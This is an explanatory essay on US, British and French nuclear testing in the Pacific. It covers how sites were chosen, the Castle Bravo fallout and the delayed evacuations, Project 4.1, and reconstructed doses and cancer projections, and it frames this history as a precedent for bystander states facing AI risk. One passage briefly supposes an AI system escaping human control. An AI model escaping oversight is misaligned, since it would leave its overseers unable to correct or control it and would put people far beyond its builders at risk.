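# Pacific nuclear testing, the claims of exposed peoples, and what they imply for AI risk

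## The tests, the places and the people exposed

Between 1946 and 1996 the United States, Britain and France exploded nuclear weapons on, over and under Pacific islands whose inhabitants had little or no say. The tests drove some communities from their land and spread radioactive debris over others. Those communities, and other governments in the region, have since sought medical care, clean land, money and an end to testing. They have used petitions, diplomacy, courts, a claims tribunal and compensation statutes, and some of these efforts continue. In October 2026 a United Nations human rights report described justice for the Marshall Islands as incomplete, according to the Pacific Islands News Association's *Marshall Islands nuclear victims still seek justice 80 years after testing began* (2026). People debating artificial intelligence (AI) draw on this history because it shows what communities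 obtained from states that had exposed them to a dangerous new technology.

### Three programmes

The American programme came first and was by far the largest. The United States carried out 67 tests at Bikini and Enewetak in the Marshall Islands from July 1946 to August 1958. Both are atolls, rings of coral reef around a lagoon, with islets a few metres above the sea. The first two tests, both in July 1946, were meant to show what atomic bombs did to warships. Beforehand, the navy moved the roughly 160 inhabitants of Bikini to another atoll, Rongerik. *Operation Crossroads* (2025), from the Institute for Science and International Security, recounts that the islanders expected to return shortly.

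*The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2025), a report funded by Greenpeace Germany, puts the combined yield of the 67 tests at 108.5 megatons. That is more than a hundred times the total yield of the atmospheric tests in Nevada. Nineteen of the bombs exceeded one megaton. The largest, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons on 1 March 1954 and dropped fallout on inhabited atolls.

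Sources differ slightly on the American figures. Makhijani assigns 23 tests to Bikini and 44 to Enewetak. The U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), has 23 at Bikini and 43 at Enewetak, and puts four other tests under "Pacific". One of those four is probably the bomb that exploded beneath a balloon at 26,000 metres, which Makhijani includes. The official list also uses Greenwich time, so the explosion of 1 July 1946 appears under 30 June in some chronologies.

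Britain tested its hydrogen bombs farther east. It exploded three at Malden Island in 1957 and then moved to Kiritimati, also called Christmas Island, where it finished in September 1958. Ruff (2022), in *British nuclear tests in the central Pacific*, counts nine explosions with a combined yield of 7.87 megatons. Nearly 14,000 British military and scientific staff travelled to the islands. They worked alongside the crews of two New Zealand frigates, nearly 300 Fijian soldiers and sailors, and plantation workers from the Gilbert Islands, who had their families with them. The authorities took these families to another island or kept them on ships during the early tests, but not during the later tests of 1958. In 1962 the United States dropped 24 bombs near Kiritimati, with about three times the total yield of the British series.

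France moved its testing from Algeria to Moruroa (often spelled Mururoa) and Fangataufa, two atolls in the south-east of French Polynesia. Nobody lived permanently on either atoll, and the nearest inhabited one, Tureia, is about 130 kilometres away. The first bomb exploded on 2 July 1966 and the last on 27 January 1996. The atmospheric tests ended in September 1974, and from June 1975 France tested in shafts drilled 500 to 1,100 metres deep into the volcanic rock.

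| Testing state | Place | Years | Explosions | Status of the place at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bikini and Enewetak, Marshall Islands | 1946–1958 | 67 tests | American military control, then a UN trust territory from 1947 |
| Britain | Malden and Kiritimati | 1957–1958 | 9 tests | British colony |
| United States | Kiritimati area | 1962 | 24 tests | British colony |
| France | Moruroa and Fangataufa | 1966–1996 | 41 atmospheric tests, 137 underground tests, 15 safety trials | French overseas territory |

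Published counts of the French atmospheric tests differ, mostly because some include safety trials. In a safety trial, engineers simulate an accident by destroying the core of a nuclear device with ordinary explosives to see whether it stays inert. The trial releases little or no nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *The Radiological Situation at the Atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa* (1998), separates the 193 French "nuclear experiments" into 178 tests and 15 safety trials, five of them in the open air and ten underground. The atmospheric total is therefore 41 without the trials and 46 with them. The test veterans' organisation LABRATS uses the higher figure in *France Pass Landmark Legislation* (2026). The medical paper *Genetic factors for differentiated thyroid cancer in French Polynesia* gives 44, which matches neither total.

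France set off 41 nuclear explosions in the open air. That count excludes its five open-air trials, which are still relevant to the contamination of the atolls because IAEA scientists found plutonium particles on the Moruroa islets where the trials took place.

### Fallout, yield and dose

An atmospheric test is a nuclear explosion in the open air, at the surface or in shallow water. Fission splits uranium or plutonium into lighter atoms, many of them radioactive. Neutrons from the explosion also make nearby material radioactive, and the blast scatters any plutonium that did not split. In a test deep underground, molten rock traps much of this radioactive material as it cools. In an atmospheric test, the debris goes into the air or the water, and the part that comes back down is called fallout.

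Where fallout lands depends heavily on the height of the explosion. If the fireball touches land or sea, it sucks up coral, soil or water. Radioactive material sticks to these coarse particles, which drop within hours, often close by. A fireball that stays clear of the surface leaves much finer debris, which drifts farther and thins out. The height of the explosion can matter more than the size of the bomb. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) explains that the Soviet Union's 50-megaton bomb of 1961 had over three times the yield of Castle Bravo but produced significantly less fallout, because its fireball never reached the ground.

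The three programmes differed in how many bombs they exploded at or near the surface. By Makhijani's count, the United States set off 60 of its 67 Marshall Islands bombs on barges, on towers or at the surface, and two more underwater. France hung most of its atmospheric devices from balloons and put only four on barges. The British bombs all burst in the air, but Ruff reports that the largest, in April 1958, exploded lower than planned and drew up water and debris, and that the wind then changed and carried the main cloud over Kiritimati.

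Fine debris can circle the globe. Drozdovitch, de Vathaire and Bouville (2021), in *Radiological Impact of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa Atolls*, traced the cloud from Aldebaran, the first French test in Polynesia. High winds blew it east to South America in 5 days, Africa in 10, Australia in 14 and New Zealand in 16. Part of the cloud broke away before South America, turned back and reached the islands west of Moruroa, including Fiji and Samoa, after 11 to 13 days, even though the prevailing wind blew east.

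The delay matters because radioactivity decays. Each radioactive substance has a half-life *T*, the time in which half of it decays, so the fraction left after a time *t* is (1/2)^(*t*/*T*). Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, has a half-life of about 8 days. A cloud that takes 16 days to reach New Zealand arrives with a quarter of its original iodine-131, before dilution and rain reduce it further. Caesium-137 and strontium-90 have half-lives of about 30 years, so they lose almost nothing to decay in two weeks and can keep land unsafe for farming long after the iodine has gone. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,110 years.

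Yield is the energy of an explosion, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. One kiloton is 10¹² calories, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons, so the total yield of the Marshall Islands tests, 108.5 megatons, equals that of about 7,200 such bombs, or one a day for nearly 20 years. This comparison shows the scale of the programme, but it is a poor guide to anyone's exposure, for the reasons just given.

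The absorbed dose, measured in grays, is the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of a person's tissue. A dose in sieverts also accounts for the biological effect of the type of radiation and, when it is given for the whole body, the sensitivity of each organ. Most doses here are small enough to state in milligrays (mGy) and millisieverts (mSv), which are thousandths of those units. The usual limit for public exposure from artificial sources is 1 mSv a year. People in Oceania receive around 1.7 mSv a year from natural radiation.

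A dose to one organ and a dose to the whole body are different quantities, though people who argue about the tests sometimes treat them as the same. Ten milligrays to the thyroid alone adds well under 1 mSv to the whole-body figure, because the thyroid is one small organ among many. That dose may still matter a good deal for the thyroid, especially in a young child.

Dose also depends on diet. Drozdovitch and colleagues report that in 1968 a one-year-old in Peru received a thyroid dose of 0.35 mGy from milk, against 0.25 mGy in Tahiti, which is far closer to the test site. The Peruvian estimate is based on 0.7 litres of milk a day and the Tahitian one on 0.37 litres, a gap large enough to account for the whole difference in dose.

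### Who governed the islands

In 1946 the Marshall Islands had no settled status. Japan had ruled them under a League of Nations mandate until American forces captured them in 1944, and the American military was in charge during the first two nuclear tests. In 1947, at the American government's request, the UN Security Council made the United States trustee of the islands, which it then governed on behalf of the United Nations as part of the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands. The trusteeship agreement allowed the United States to build military bases there. It also required the United States to "protect the health of the inhabitants" and to guard them against the loss of their land. Sixty-five of the 67 tests took place while this agreement was in force.

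Malden and Kiritimati belonged to the Gilbert and Ellice Islands Colony, which Britain governed as a possession, without a trusteeship agreement. French Polynesia was an overseas territory and so part of the French Republic. Its people were French citizens who could vote in French elections, but the government in Paris decided defence policy.

Kiribati, which includes Malden and Kiritimati, became independent in 1979. The Marshall Islands became independent in 1986 under a compact of free association with the United States. French Polynesia still belongs to France.

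### Three kinds of claimant

A people's legal status largely decided whether they could complain, and to whom. Only states can bring a case before the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, so peoples without their own state could not. The Marshallese, as inhabitants of a trust territory, could petition the United Nations. The Gilbertese and the French Polynesians depended mainly on the courts, parliaments and goodwill of the state that was testing on their islands.

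Third states downwind neither conducted nor hosted the tests but received some of the fallout. The main examples are Australia, New Zealand, the Pacific island states and the western countries of South America. They had diplomats and, under certain conditions, access to the International Court, but they could seldom show much physical harm. Drozdovitch and colleagues estimate that thyroid doses to children outside French Polynesia stayed below 1 mGy during the French atmospheric tests, and judge a measurable effect on health in those places very unlikely. With doses that low, a claim has to rest mostly on the lack of consent. Japan is the exception among third states, because fallout from Castle Bravo made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat seriously ill.

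The Marshall Islands and Kiribati became independent after the tests on their territory had ended. Each can now act as a state over injuries that occurred before it became one. The Marshall Islands negotiated the settlement of its nuclear claims with the United States while it was still negotiating its independence.

The same people could fit different descriptions at different times. The Marshallese petitioned as a people without a state in 1954 and went to the International Court of Justice as a state sixty years later. Fiji was a British colony when its men served at Kiritimati, and an independent neighbour by the time France stopped atmospheric testing. The servicemen are a somewhat separate case because their claims are mainly against the governments that sent them.

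### AI and the three senses of precedent

In AI, as in nuclear testing, the people who decide to take a risk are not the only ones who bear it. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese and some with strong government backing, are competing to build the most capable systems first. If such a system escaped human control, or if someone used it to cause a catastrophe, the damage would spread beyond the country that built it. Most governments have no leading AI laboratory and no say in how fast the work goes or what precautions it needs. Like New Zealand during the French tests, they are bystander states, which bear some of the risk of a dangerous activity they take no part in. Unlike fallout, a physical substance that scientists can trace to a particular explosion, the worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened.

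Whether the Pacific tests are a precedent for these states depends on which of at least three senses of the word is meant. A legal precedent is a ruling or settled rule that a court would apply, or at least take seriously, in a new case. A political precedent is evidence of what claims achieve and which kinds of pressure made a powerful state stop, pay or disclose. A moral precedent is a judgement people have already made about similar conduct, such as that a government may not expose outsiders to serious danger for the sake of its own security.

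In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for losses from Castle Bravo and other tests. The payment is weak legal authority because the United States made it *ex gratia*, that is, without admitting legal liability. It is much more useful as political evidence. Japan, an ally whose public was furious, received the money within a year of the explosion, while the National Security Archive dates the first compensation to Marshallese victims of the same explosion to the mid-1960s. The payment's moral weight is harder to settle, because American officials may have felt that they owed the fishermen something or may only have wanted to protect the alliance.

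## How the testing states decided to expose others

In the winter of 1945–46 the U.S. Navy wanted a place to explode atomic bombs among warships. It needed a sheltered anchorage about 10 kilometres long, with mild weather, within 1,600 kilometres of a base for heavy bombers. The site also had to be extremely remote, with few inhabitants or preferably none. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013) lists these criteria and traces later American decisions through the files of the organisation that ran the tests. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and Ristvet at the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They defend the testers on most points, which makes their concessions more credible.

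Enewetak was perhaps the better site because it was more isolated and already had airfields, but the navy was still using it. That left Bikini, where 162 people lived on land they owned.

### The agreement at Bikini

Navy officials in Washington announced the choice of Bikini in late January 1946. Commodore Ben Wyatt, the American military governor of the Marshalls, flew in to ask the islanders to leave on 10 February, after the decision was already public. According to Peace and Health Blog's *Able nuclear test 1 July 1946* (2026), the Americans told the islanders that the tests were for the "good of mankind and to end all world wars", and made only an oral agreement with their leader, Juda.

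The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that 165 Bikinians "voted to leave their homes", but that figure cannot be a count of votes because it covers practically the whole population, including children. Film of Wyatt putting his request to the islanders under a palm tree is also weak evidence, because they were re-enacting the meeting for the cameras. CriticalPast's catalogue entry, *Commodore Ben Wyatt asks Bikini Atoll natives to voluntary relocate*, dates the footage to 6 March, more than three weeks after the real meeting.

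Kunkle and Ristvet say that the navy decided on the move only after the island's leaders had considered and approved it. They also concede that a powerful nation was asking a favour of a small group it had just freed from a harsh occupation, and that Marshallese custom offered no way to refuse such a request. The islanders knew very little about what they were accepting. Nobody could have told them how long they would be away, because nobody had yet exploded a nuclear weapon under water or measured what it would do to a lagoon. The islanders did have some choice of destination, and they picked Rongerik from several "temporary" homes.

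After the first tests, Time's *Atomic Age* described Rongerik as just as large and green as Bikini, and reported that Juda was already asking Wyatt to let his people go home. The navy had expected the bombs to wreck Bikini so badly that nobody would miss it, but the palms were still standing. Rongerik did not have enough food for the newcomers, who also believed that bad spirits haunted it. A fire in May 1947 destroyed most of the coconut trees, and by early 1948 the people were starving. In March the navy moved them to tents beside a runway at Kwajalein, and in November to Kili, an island with no lagoon. If the Bikinians consented to anything in 1946, it was to a short absence, which their leader asked to end within months.

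The Americans made little show of asking the people of Enewetak for permission. President Truman approved the atoll as a permanent test site on 2 December 1947. That autumn the authorities had taken its leaders to see another atoll, Ujelang, and on 21 December they moved 145 people there. Ujelang had 274 acres of usable land, compared with 1,761 on Enewetak. Robert Lovett, a senior official, suggested that the press release mention that the people, whom American forces had moved during the war, were no longer living in any historic home.

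### Larger bombs and fewer evacuations

For the 1946 tests, the navy also temporarily moved the people of Enewetak, Rongelap and Wotho, because nobody knew how far the contamination would spread. Each bomb had a yield of 23 kilotons. In 1954, the United States did not move the people of Rongelap before testing a bomb with a planned yield about 260 times as large.

Planners had already been wrong once, about the underwater test of July 1946. They calculated that the column of radioactive water would rise 12,000 to 20,000 feet and spread its contents thinly. William Penney, a British physicist with the task force, warned in June that their method was flawed and that 8,000 feet was more likely. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, his superiors ignored him. The column reached 5,500 feet and drenched the target fleet.

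Mike, the first full-scale hydrogen device, misled planners in the opposite direction. It exploded at Enewetak in November 1952 with a yield of 10.4 megatons. As a precaution, the task force had taken the people of Ujelang aboard a ship. After the test, the task force's scientists could account for only about 5 per cent of the debris. Many concluded that the rest was trapped in the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above about 60,000 feet in the tropics, and would lose most of its radioactivity before it came down.

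Another explanation was that Mike's debris had fallen into the sea, where nobody was measuring. Scientists at a meeting in December 1953 recognised that no measurement would have detected such fallout, but by then the planners of the next series, Operation Castle, had relaxed their precautions. With budgets tight, they resolved to make "every effort" to avoid evacuating islanders.

Several people inside the programme saw the danger. Thomas Shipman, head of the health division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1953 that there could never be "any positive assurance" that fallout would miss inhabited islands. On 11 December General Percy Clarkson, who commanded the task force, warned the navy's Pacific command of a remote possibility of fallout on populated atolls. The command would not set ships aside for an evacuation. The task force also offered film badges to record the islanders' doses, but the command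 rejected them as impractical across so many atolls.

### Why the forecast for Castle Bravo failed

Castle Bravo, the first shot of the series, yielded 15 megatons. The planned yield was 6 megatons according to the National Security Archive, 5 to 6 according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and 6 to 7 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

The error lay in the fuel. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is scarce and decays, so Bravo's designers arranged for the bomb to make its own from a solid, lithium deuteride. When a neutron (n) strikes lithium-6, the products are helium and tritium, and the tritium then fuses with deuterium and releases another neutron:

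⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

³H + ²H → ⁴He + n

Only about 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute little. But a sufficiently fast neutron breaks up lithium-7 as well:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This reaction also makes tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* calls the result a "tritium bonus". The extra neutrons also split more of the bomb's uranium, which is the main source of radioactive debris. The physics is clear enough, but the National Security Archive notes that the government still classifies how and why the scientists got the yield wrong.

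Kunkle and Ristvet dispute that the larger yield caused the disaster. The task force had asked the designers for an upper limit, and the one they sent on 18 February allowed for a yield as large as 15 megatons. The designers did not expect such a yield, but advised allowing for it in safety planning. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already used an even higher figure to decide how far away aircraft should stay.

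In their view, the forecasters were wrong mainly about the shape of the cloud. The forecasters treated the source of the fallout as a cylinder 24 kilometres wide, reaching from the reef to the bottom of the stratosphere, and assumed that debris above that height would stay there. The fireball instead lifted ten million tons of pulverised coral to about 115,000 feet, where the cloud spread to some 160 kilometres across. Much of the coral was in heavy grains that fell quickly. The extra width pushes the edge of the fallout about 68 kilometres farther out on each side. Rongelap Island lay about 64 kilometres outside the predicted danger zone.

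A seven-megaton test later in the series made a cloud almost as tall as Bravo's and, after ten minutes, about 72 kilometres wide. Kunkle and Ristvet infer from this that Bravo would have contaminated Rongelap even at its planned yield. The comparison is persuasive evidence of where the fallout would have landed but weaker evidence of how much, since a smaller explosion would have made less radioactive material.

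### The decision to fire

At midnight, less than seven hours before the shot, weather officers told the commanders that winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet were light and variable. On the most pessimistic assumption, these winds would carry debris towards Rongelap and Rongerik. The commanders discussed Rongelap by name and decided that fallout would take 12 to 15 hours to get there, too long to be dangerous. The delay mattered because the radioactivity of fresh fallout drops roughly as *t*^(−1.2), where *t* is the time since the explosion. Debris that arrives after 5 hours is about three times as radioactive as the same debris after 13.

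The commanders judged the outlook for Bikini itself unfavourable and moved the smaller, slower ships from at least 30 miles away to at least 50, but they moved no islanders. Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer for the Bikinians, argued before Congress in 1994 that moving the ships showed officials knew the Marshallese were in danger. Kunkle and Ristvet call the idea that commanders knowingly exposed the Marshallese "insulting nonsense", because the forecast showed danger only near Bikini. The minutes of the briefing support Kunkle and Ristvet on what the commanders believed. They also show that the commanders had considered a wind towards Rongelap and dismissed it, relying on a fallout model that nobody had properly tested at this scale.

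The low winds had little effect on the fallout, since most of it came from the top of the cloud. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, nevertheless told the press on 31 March that the wind had shifted. The task force's own officers objected within days. The important upper winds had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. A later account, *The Bravo Accident*, repeats Strauss's claim.

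The islanders had almost no warning. In February, American officials told Rongelap's leaders that there would be tests at Bikini that year, but gave them no advice about fallout. The official "Danger Area" around the test site did not help them, because it was meant to stop foreign ships and aircraft from learning the yields. An early draft of its boundary would have cut Rongelap off from Ailinginae, the neighbouring atoll where its people fished, and might have forced the navy to move them. After considering the islanders' needs, officials redrew the boundary just west of Ailinginae, and the people stayed.

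### Three days in March

Bravo exploded at 6:45 in the morning. Kunkle and Ristvet reconstruct what followed from ships' reports and radio messages.

| Local time | Hours after the explosion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 10:00 | 3 | People on Rongelap notice fallout |
| 1 March, 14:50 | 8 | A radiation meter at the American weather station on Rongerik goes off its scale |
| 1 March, 16:00 | 9 | A report of the reading reaches the radiation officer on the command ship |
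| 1 March, 19:45 | 13 | An aircraft reports contamination near Rongerik |
| 2 March, 00:10 | 17 | The 28 Americans on Rongerik receive orders to stay inside metal buildings |
| 2 March, 11:30 | 29 | The evacuation of those Americans begins |
| 2 March, 13:40 | 31 | A survey flight reports dangerous radiation at Rongelap, and Clarkson orders an evacuation |
| 2 March, 18:30 | 36 | Monitors on Rongelap measure 1,400 milliroentgens an hour |
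| 3 March, 11:30 | 53 | The last residents leave Rongelap |
| 4 March, 12:51 | 78 | The last residents leave Utrik |

Some of the delay came from bad luck and poor organisation. The commanders doubted the Rongerik meter because an aircraft had just reported clean air in the area, but the aircraft was not where they thought it was. That evening they asked for two survey flights, but the messages sat in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours. Other delays followed from decisions made before the test. No ships were standing by, so destroyers had to sail from their patrol stations near Bikini, and the task force needed permission from the trust territory's administrators to move anyone.

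Kunkle and Ristvet concede that by nine o'clock on the first evening, the commanders had enough information to work out that Rongerik, and by inference Rongelap, needed evacuating. The ship began taking people off Rongelap a day and a half later. Rongelap's residents received their first American advice, which was to wash and stay indoors, 18 hours after the servicemen on Rongerik were ordered to take shelter. By then Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, had closed the wells on his own initiative, during a drought.

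The roentgen is a unit of exposure to gamma rays, and 1,000 milliroentgens give a person a dose of roughly 10 millisieverts. The task force allowed its own members 3,900 milliroentgens for the whole operation. At the rate the monitors measured, a person outdoors on Rongelap would have exceeded that limit in under three hours.

The commanders never evacuated Ailuk, an atoll south of Utrik with about 400 people. They expected a lifetime exposure there of just under 20,000 milliroentgens, five times the limit for their own personnel. They reasoned that this would cause no medical problems and was below the limit for the crews who flew through the clouds to take samples. Those airmen had volunteered and been trained about radiation. Two destroyers were available, and evacuating the islanders on 4 March would have cut their exposure to about a third. Kunkle and Ristvet's total of about 665 overexposed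 people seems to include Ailuk, since it equals the sum of the 236 evacuated Marshallese, the 28 servicemen and Ailuk's 401 listed inhabitants.

In December 1954 Strauss wrote to the secretary of state that the people of Rongelap and Utrik had left "immediately" after the test.

### Project 4.1

On 5 March, two days after the evacuation of Rongelap, the head of the military's nuclear weapons project asked to study the exposed people. The task force agreed and set up the study on 8 March as Project 4.1, under a navy doctor, Eugene Cronkite. The team treated the evacuees at Kwajalein, tracked their blood counts, skin burns and hair loss, and compared them with unexposed Marshallese and Americans. Popular Mechanics' *How a U.S. Bomb Test Became a Nuclear Disaster* (2026) describes the project as both medical care and a rare chance to measure what fallout does to people. The project's staff could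 discuss its purpose and findings only with those who had a "need to know".

Many Marshallese believe that the exposure was a deliberate experiment. Tony deBrum, a Marshallese senator who had been a boy on Likiep atoll in 1954, argued this in 1994. He cited a list of Castle's scientific projects, dated 10 November 1953, that includes Project 4.1. If the entry were as old as the document, it would show that officials were already planning to study exposed people nearly four months before the explosion.

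Kunkle and Ristvet say the entry was added later. In April 1954 the task force circulated changes to the list, which clerks typed on slips of paper and attached to existing copies. On the copy that became public, nobody had initialled or dated the slip as the rules required. The number 4.1 had belonged to a proposed study of neutrons and mice, which planners dropped in spring 1953 because mice close enough to receive the neutrons would burn up. The other planning papers from that year contain no medical research, and Cronkite was in Maryland when the bomb went off.

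This is a good explanation, but it comes from the institutions under suspicion, and their files have gaps. Kunkle and Ristvet could not find the recordings of command discussions that an early plan had called for, and they acknowledge that someone may have left them out because they reflected badly on the commanders. Still, a presidential advisory committee on radiation experiments, which had no stake in the answer, also found no evidence in 1995 that the exposure was deliberate. Cronkite, Bond and colleagues described the exposure as accidental in the title of their final report, *Study of Response of Human Beings Accidentally Exposed to Significant Fallout Radiation*.

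The complaint is strongest about the research that followed the accident, which was deliberate. Shipman wrote that "purely by luck" the Americans had obtained "unusually good results on humans". Cronkite recommended that the Rongelap people receive no further radiation for at least 12 years, but the authorities took them home after three years, when the external gamma dose rate on the island was about eight times the natural level. AEC-sponsored doctors then described life there as an opportunity for "a most valuable ecological radiation study". Kunkle and Ristvet themselves question whether the exposed people should have returned so soon.

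### How Britain and France chose their sites

Britain chose its Pacific sites after other governments had turned it down. Australia had accepted British atomic tests but would not allow hydrogen bomb tests. In 1955, New Zealand refused to let Britain use the Kermadec Islands. Malden and Kiritimati belonged to a colony, so London needed no other government's permission. British ministers were also in a hurry because they expected international pressure to end atmospheric testing before Britain had a hydrogen bomb.

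The planners of the British series, Operation Grapple, knew what had happened at Rongelap. They declared a large danger area around Malden and planned for bombs to explode high enough to keep the fireball off the water. They also decided how much radiation islanders could receive. Nic Maclellan's history *Grappling with the Bomb* (2017) quotes planning papers from late 1956 that separate people who wore shoes and clothes and washed from "primitive peoples", who supposedly did not. The written limit was stricter for the second group, since fallout would stay longer on bare skin. But the planners were prepared to accept doses roughly 15 times the international recommendation, and they expected a slight health hazard to the "primitive" group alone.

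France began testing in the Algerian Sahara in 1960. The agreement that ended the Algerian war in 1962 let France keep the desert sites for only five more years, so it needed a replacement, especially for large atmospheric tests. The historian Jean-Marc Regnault has shown that French officers were already considering Polynesia in the late 1950s, while Algeria was still French, so the loss of Algeria was not the only reason to look elsewhere. In 1960 the government also proposed underground tests in Corsica, but withdrew the plan when Corsicans protested.

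De Gaulle's government settled on Moruroa in 1962 and informed Polynesian politicians afterwards. In February 1964 a standing committee of the territory's assembly gave Moruroa and Fangataufa to the French state free of charge, by three votes with two abstentions. This procedure was more formal than the American request to the Bikinians in 1946, but it had a similar weakness, because work on the test centre was already under way and the committee had no power over French defence policy.

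### The reasons officials gave

All three governments gave national security as their main reason. The American case in 1954 was serious. In August 1953 the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear bomb that an aircraft could carry, while the American Mike device had weighed 36 tonnes and filled a three-storey building. Kunkle and Ristvet report that some scientists, senators and generals thought the future of the "Free World" might depend on Bravo. That was a reason to test soon, but not to leave people on Rongelap during the test. Sixteen months earlier, the task force had put the population of Ujelang on a ship.

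The task force also considered dropping some of the Castle devices from aircraft, which would have greatly reduced the fallout. It rejected the idea mainly because scientists needed instruments close to the explosion, but also partly for safety. The devices were probably too heavy for Enewetak's runway, so the bomber would have had to take off from Hawaii with a device that lacked the usual protection against accidental explosion. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, considered such a takeoff near Honolulu "a very dubious" proposition. Officials would not accept a small chance of disaster for an American city, and the method they used instead put the people of the atolls at risk.

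Testing far from cities limited how many people an accident could harm, but the governments also valued distance for political reasons. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, Truman opposed tests in the continental United States in 1947 because he wanted the world to think the bombs were too powerful to test there, not because of health or safety. When the Korean War made a domestic site desirable, the US government opened one in Nevada, where its scientists thought tests below 50 kilotons were feasible. It held the far larger Castle tests in the Marshall Islands.

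The claim that doses would be small was an honest forecast in 1954, but it had little evidence behind it, as the scientists who met in December 1953 had reason to know. It became harder to defend as evidence accumulated. After the Bravo test, American commanders enlarged the danger zone from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles. Britain concluded that its bombs should burst high in the air, although its largest one burst too low. France could draw on all of this experience when it began testing in Polynesia in 1966, yet it exploded its first bomb there on a barge at the surface of the lagoon.

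## How exposure and illness were measured, and who held the data

Fallout from that first French bomb, Aldebaran, reached the Gambier Islands in under 11 hours. The authorities evacuated a visiting French minister before the cloud arrived but did not warn the islanders, many of whom drank rainwater collected from their roofs. Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed (2021) describe this in *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, using French military files. Officials sent to check the islands' food suggested it might be necessary to understate the doses to keep the inhabitants' trust.

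Exposed people who later fell ill had no measurements of their own. In the Marshall Islands, the navy turned down an offer of film badges for them. Scientists therefore had to work out their doses decades later, mostly from readings that the testing states took.

### Rebuilding a dose

The National Cancer Institute (NCI), a US federal research agency, made the most thorough reconstruction. In 2004 a Senate committee asked it how many illnesses the tests had caused in the Marshall Islands. NCI scientists produced a rough estimate that year and a much more detailed one in 2010. *Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands*, by Simon, Bouville and colleagues, summarises the method.

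Researchers first estimated how much fallout landed on each atoll after each test, and when. They used radiation readings from the 1950s, sticky film that had caught falling dust, and surveys of caesium-137 in the soil from 1978 and the early 1990s. Of the 66 tests they counted, 20 had left measurable fallout on atolls other than the test sites. They calculated the amounts of about 60 other radioactive substances from the caesium measurements, using the known make-up of bomb debris.

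The dose from radiation outside the body was fairly easy to estimate. Researchers took the outdoor radiation level 12 hours after each test, added up the exposure until 1970 as the level declined, and converted the total into a dose. They did not reduce the dose for time spent indoors, because palm-frond houses block very few gamma rays.

The dose from swallowed fallout was much harder. People ate and prepared food outdoors, so particles settled on their meals, plates and hands. About two weeks after Castle Bravo, American staff had collected urine from adults who had been on Rongelap, Ailinginae and Rongerik. The iodine-131 in these pooled samples showed roughly how much each group had taken in. For the other atolls, the scientists assumed that intake rose in proportion to fallout:

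intake on an atoll = fallout on that atoll × (intake ÷ fallout on the sampled atolls)

The estimates of swallowed fallout for the whole country are based on a few samples from three atolls. It is reasonable to assume that these samples represent other atolls where people lived in similar ways, but nobody can check this for an atoll that was never sampled.

The last step converts intake into a dose for each organ. Because a child's thyroid is small, the same amount of iodine gives it a larger dose than an adult's. Simon and colleagues estimate total thyroid doses on Rongelap of about 9,200 mGy for adults and 23,000 mGy for infants.

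Some dose estimates are much less certain than others. For external doses on Rongelap, the true figure has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 1.2 of the central estimate. For internal doses on the less contaminated atolls, that factor is 3. On Majuro, now the capital, the estimate for an adult's thyroid dose from swallowed fallout is 23 mGy, with a 90 per cent range of 1.5 to 110. These figures are for a typical resident, and a claimant who ate different food or was visiting another atoll may have received a very different dose.

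### Cancer projections for the Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands lacked cancer records good enough to count the extra cases, so Land, Bouville and colleagues calculated them in *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks from Exposure to Regional Radioactive Fallout*. They combined the new dose estimates with risk estimates from other irradiated groups, mainly the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They based the ordinary cancer rate on American figures, adjusted towards those of native Hawaiians.

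One projection is that 24,783 people exposed between 1948 and 1970 would develop about 10,600 cancers without any fallout, and 170 more because of it. The 90 per cent range for the extra cancers is 44 to 380.

| Where people lived | Typical adult thyroid dose, all tests | Thyroid cancers due to fallout | All cancers due to fallout (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap and Ailinginae, 82 people exposed to Bravo | 9,200 mGy on Rongelap, about 3,000 on Ailinginae | 95% | 55% (28–69%) |
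| Utrik | 890 mGy | 71% | 10% (2.4–22%) |
| Kwajalein and other mid-latitude atolls | 130 mGy | 25% | 2.2% (0.5–4.8%) |
| Majuro and other southern atolls | 30 mGy | 12% | 0.8% (0.2–1.8%) |

Individual risk was by far the highest on Rongelap, but most of the 170 extra cancers are in the larger populations farther south, where each person's risk rose only slightly. Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utrik account for about 53 of the 170.

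Bravo was not the main source of exposure everywhere. On Kwajalein, it gave adults only 5 per cent of their thyroid dose, while Yankee, a later shot in the same series, gave them 37 per cent. Adults on Ailuk, which the commanders chose not to evacuate, received a total thyroid dose of about 220 mGy, a quarter of the figure for Utrik.

A rough estimate in 2004, meant to avoid being too low, projected 530 extra cancers. In 2010, more detailed dose estimates cut the projected thyroid cases from 262 to 50 and the colon cases from 157 to 16. The total fell by two-thirds, to 170, even though the later study covered about twice as many people. The 2010 figure is better because it uses far more data, but such a large change within six years is a good reason not to treat 170 as a count.

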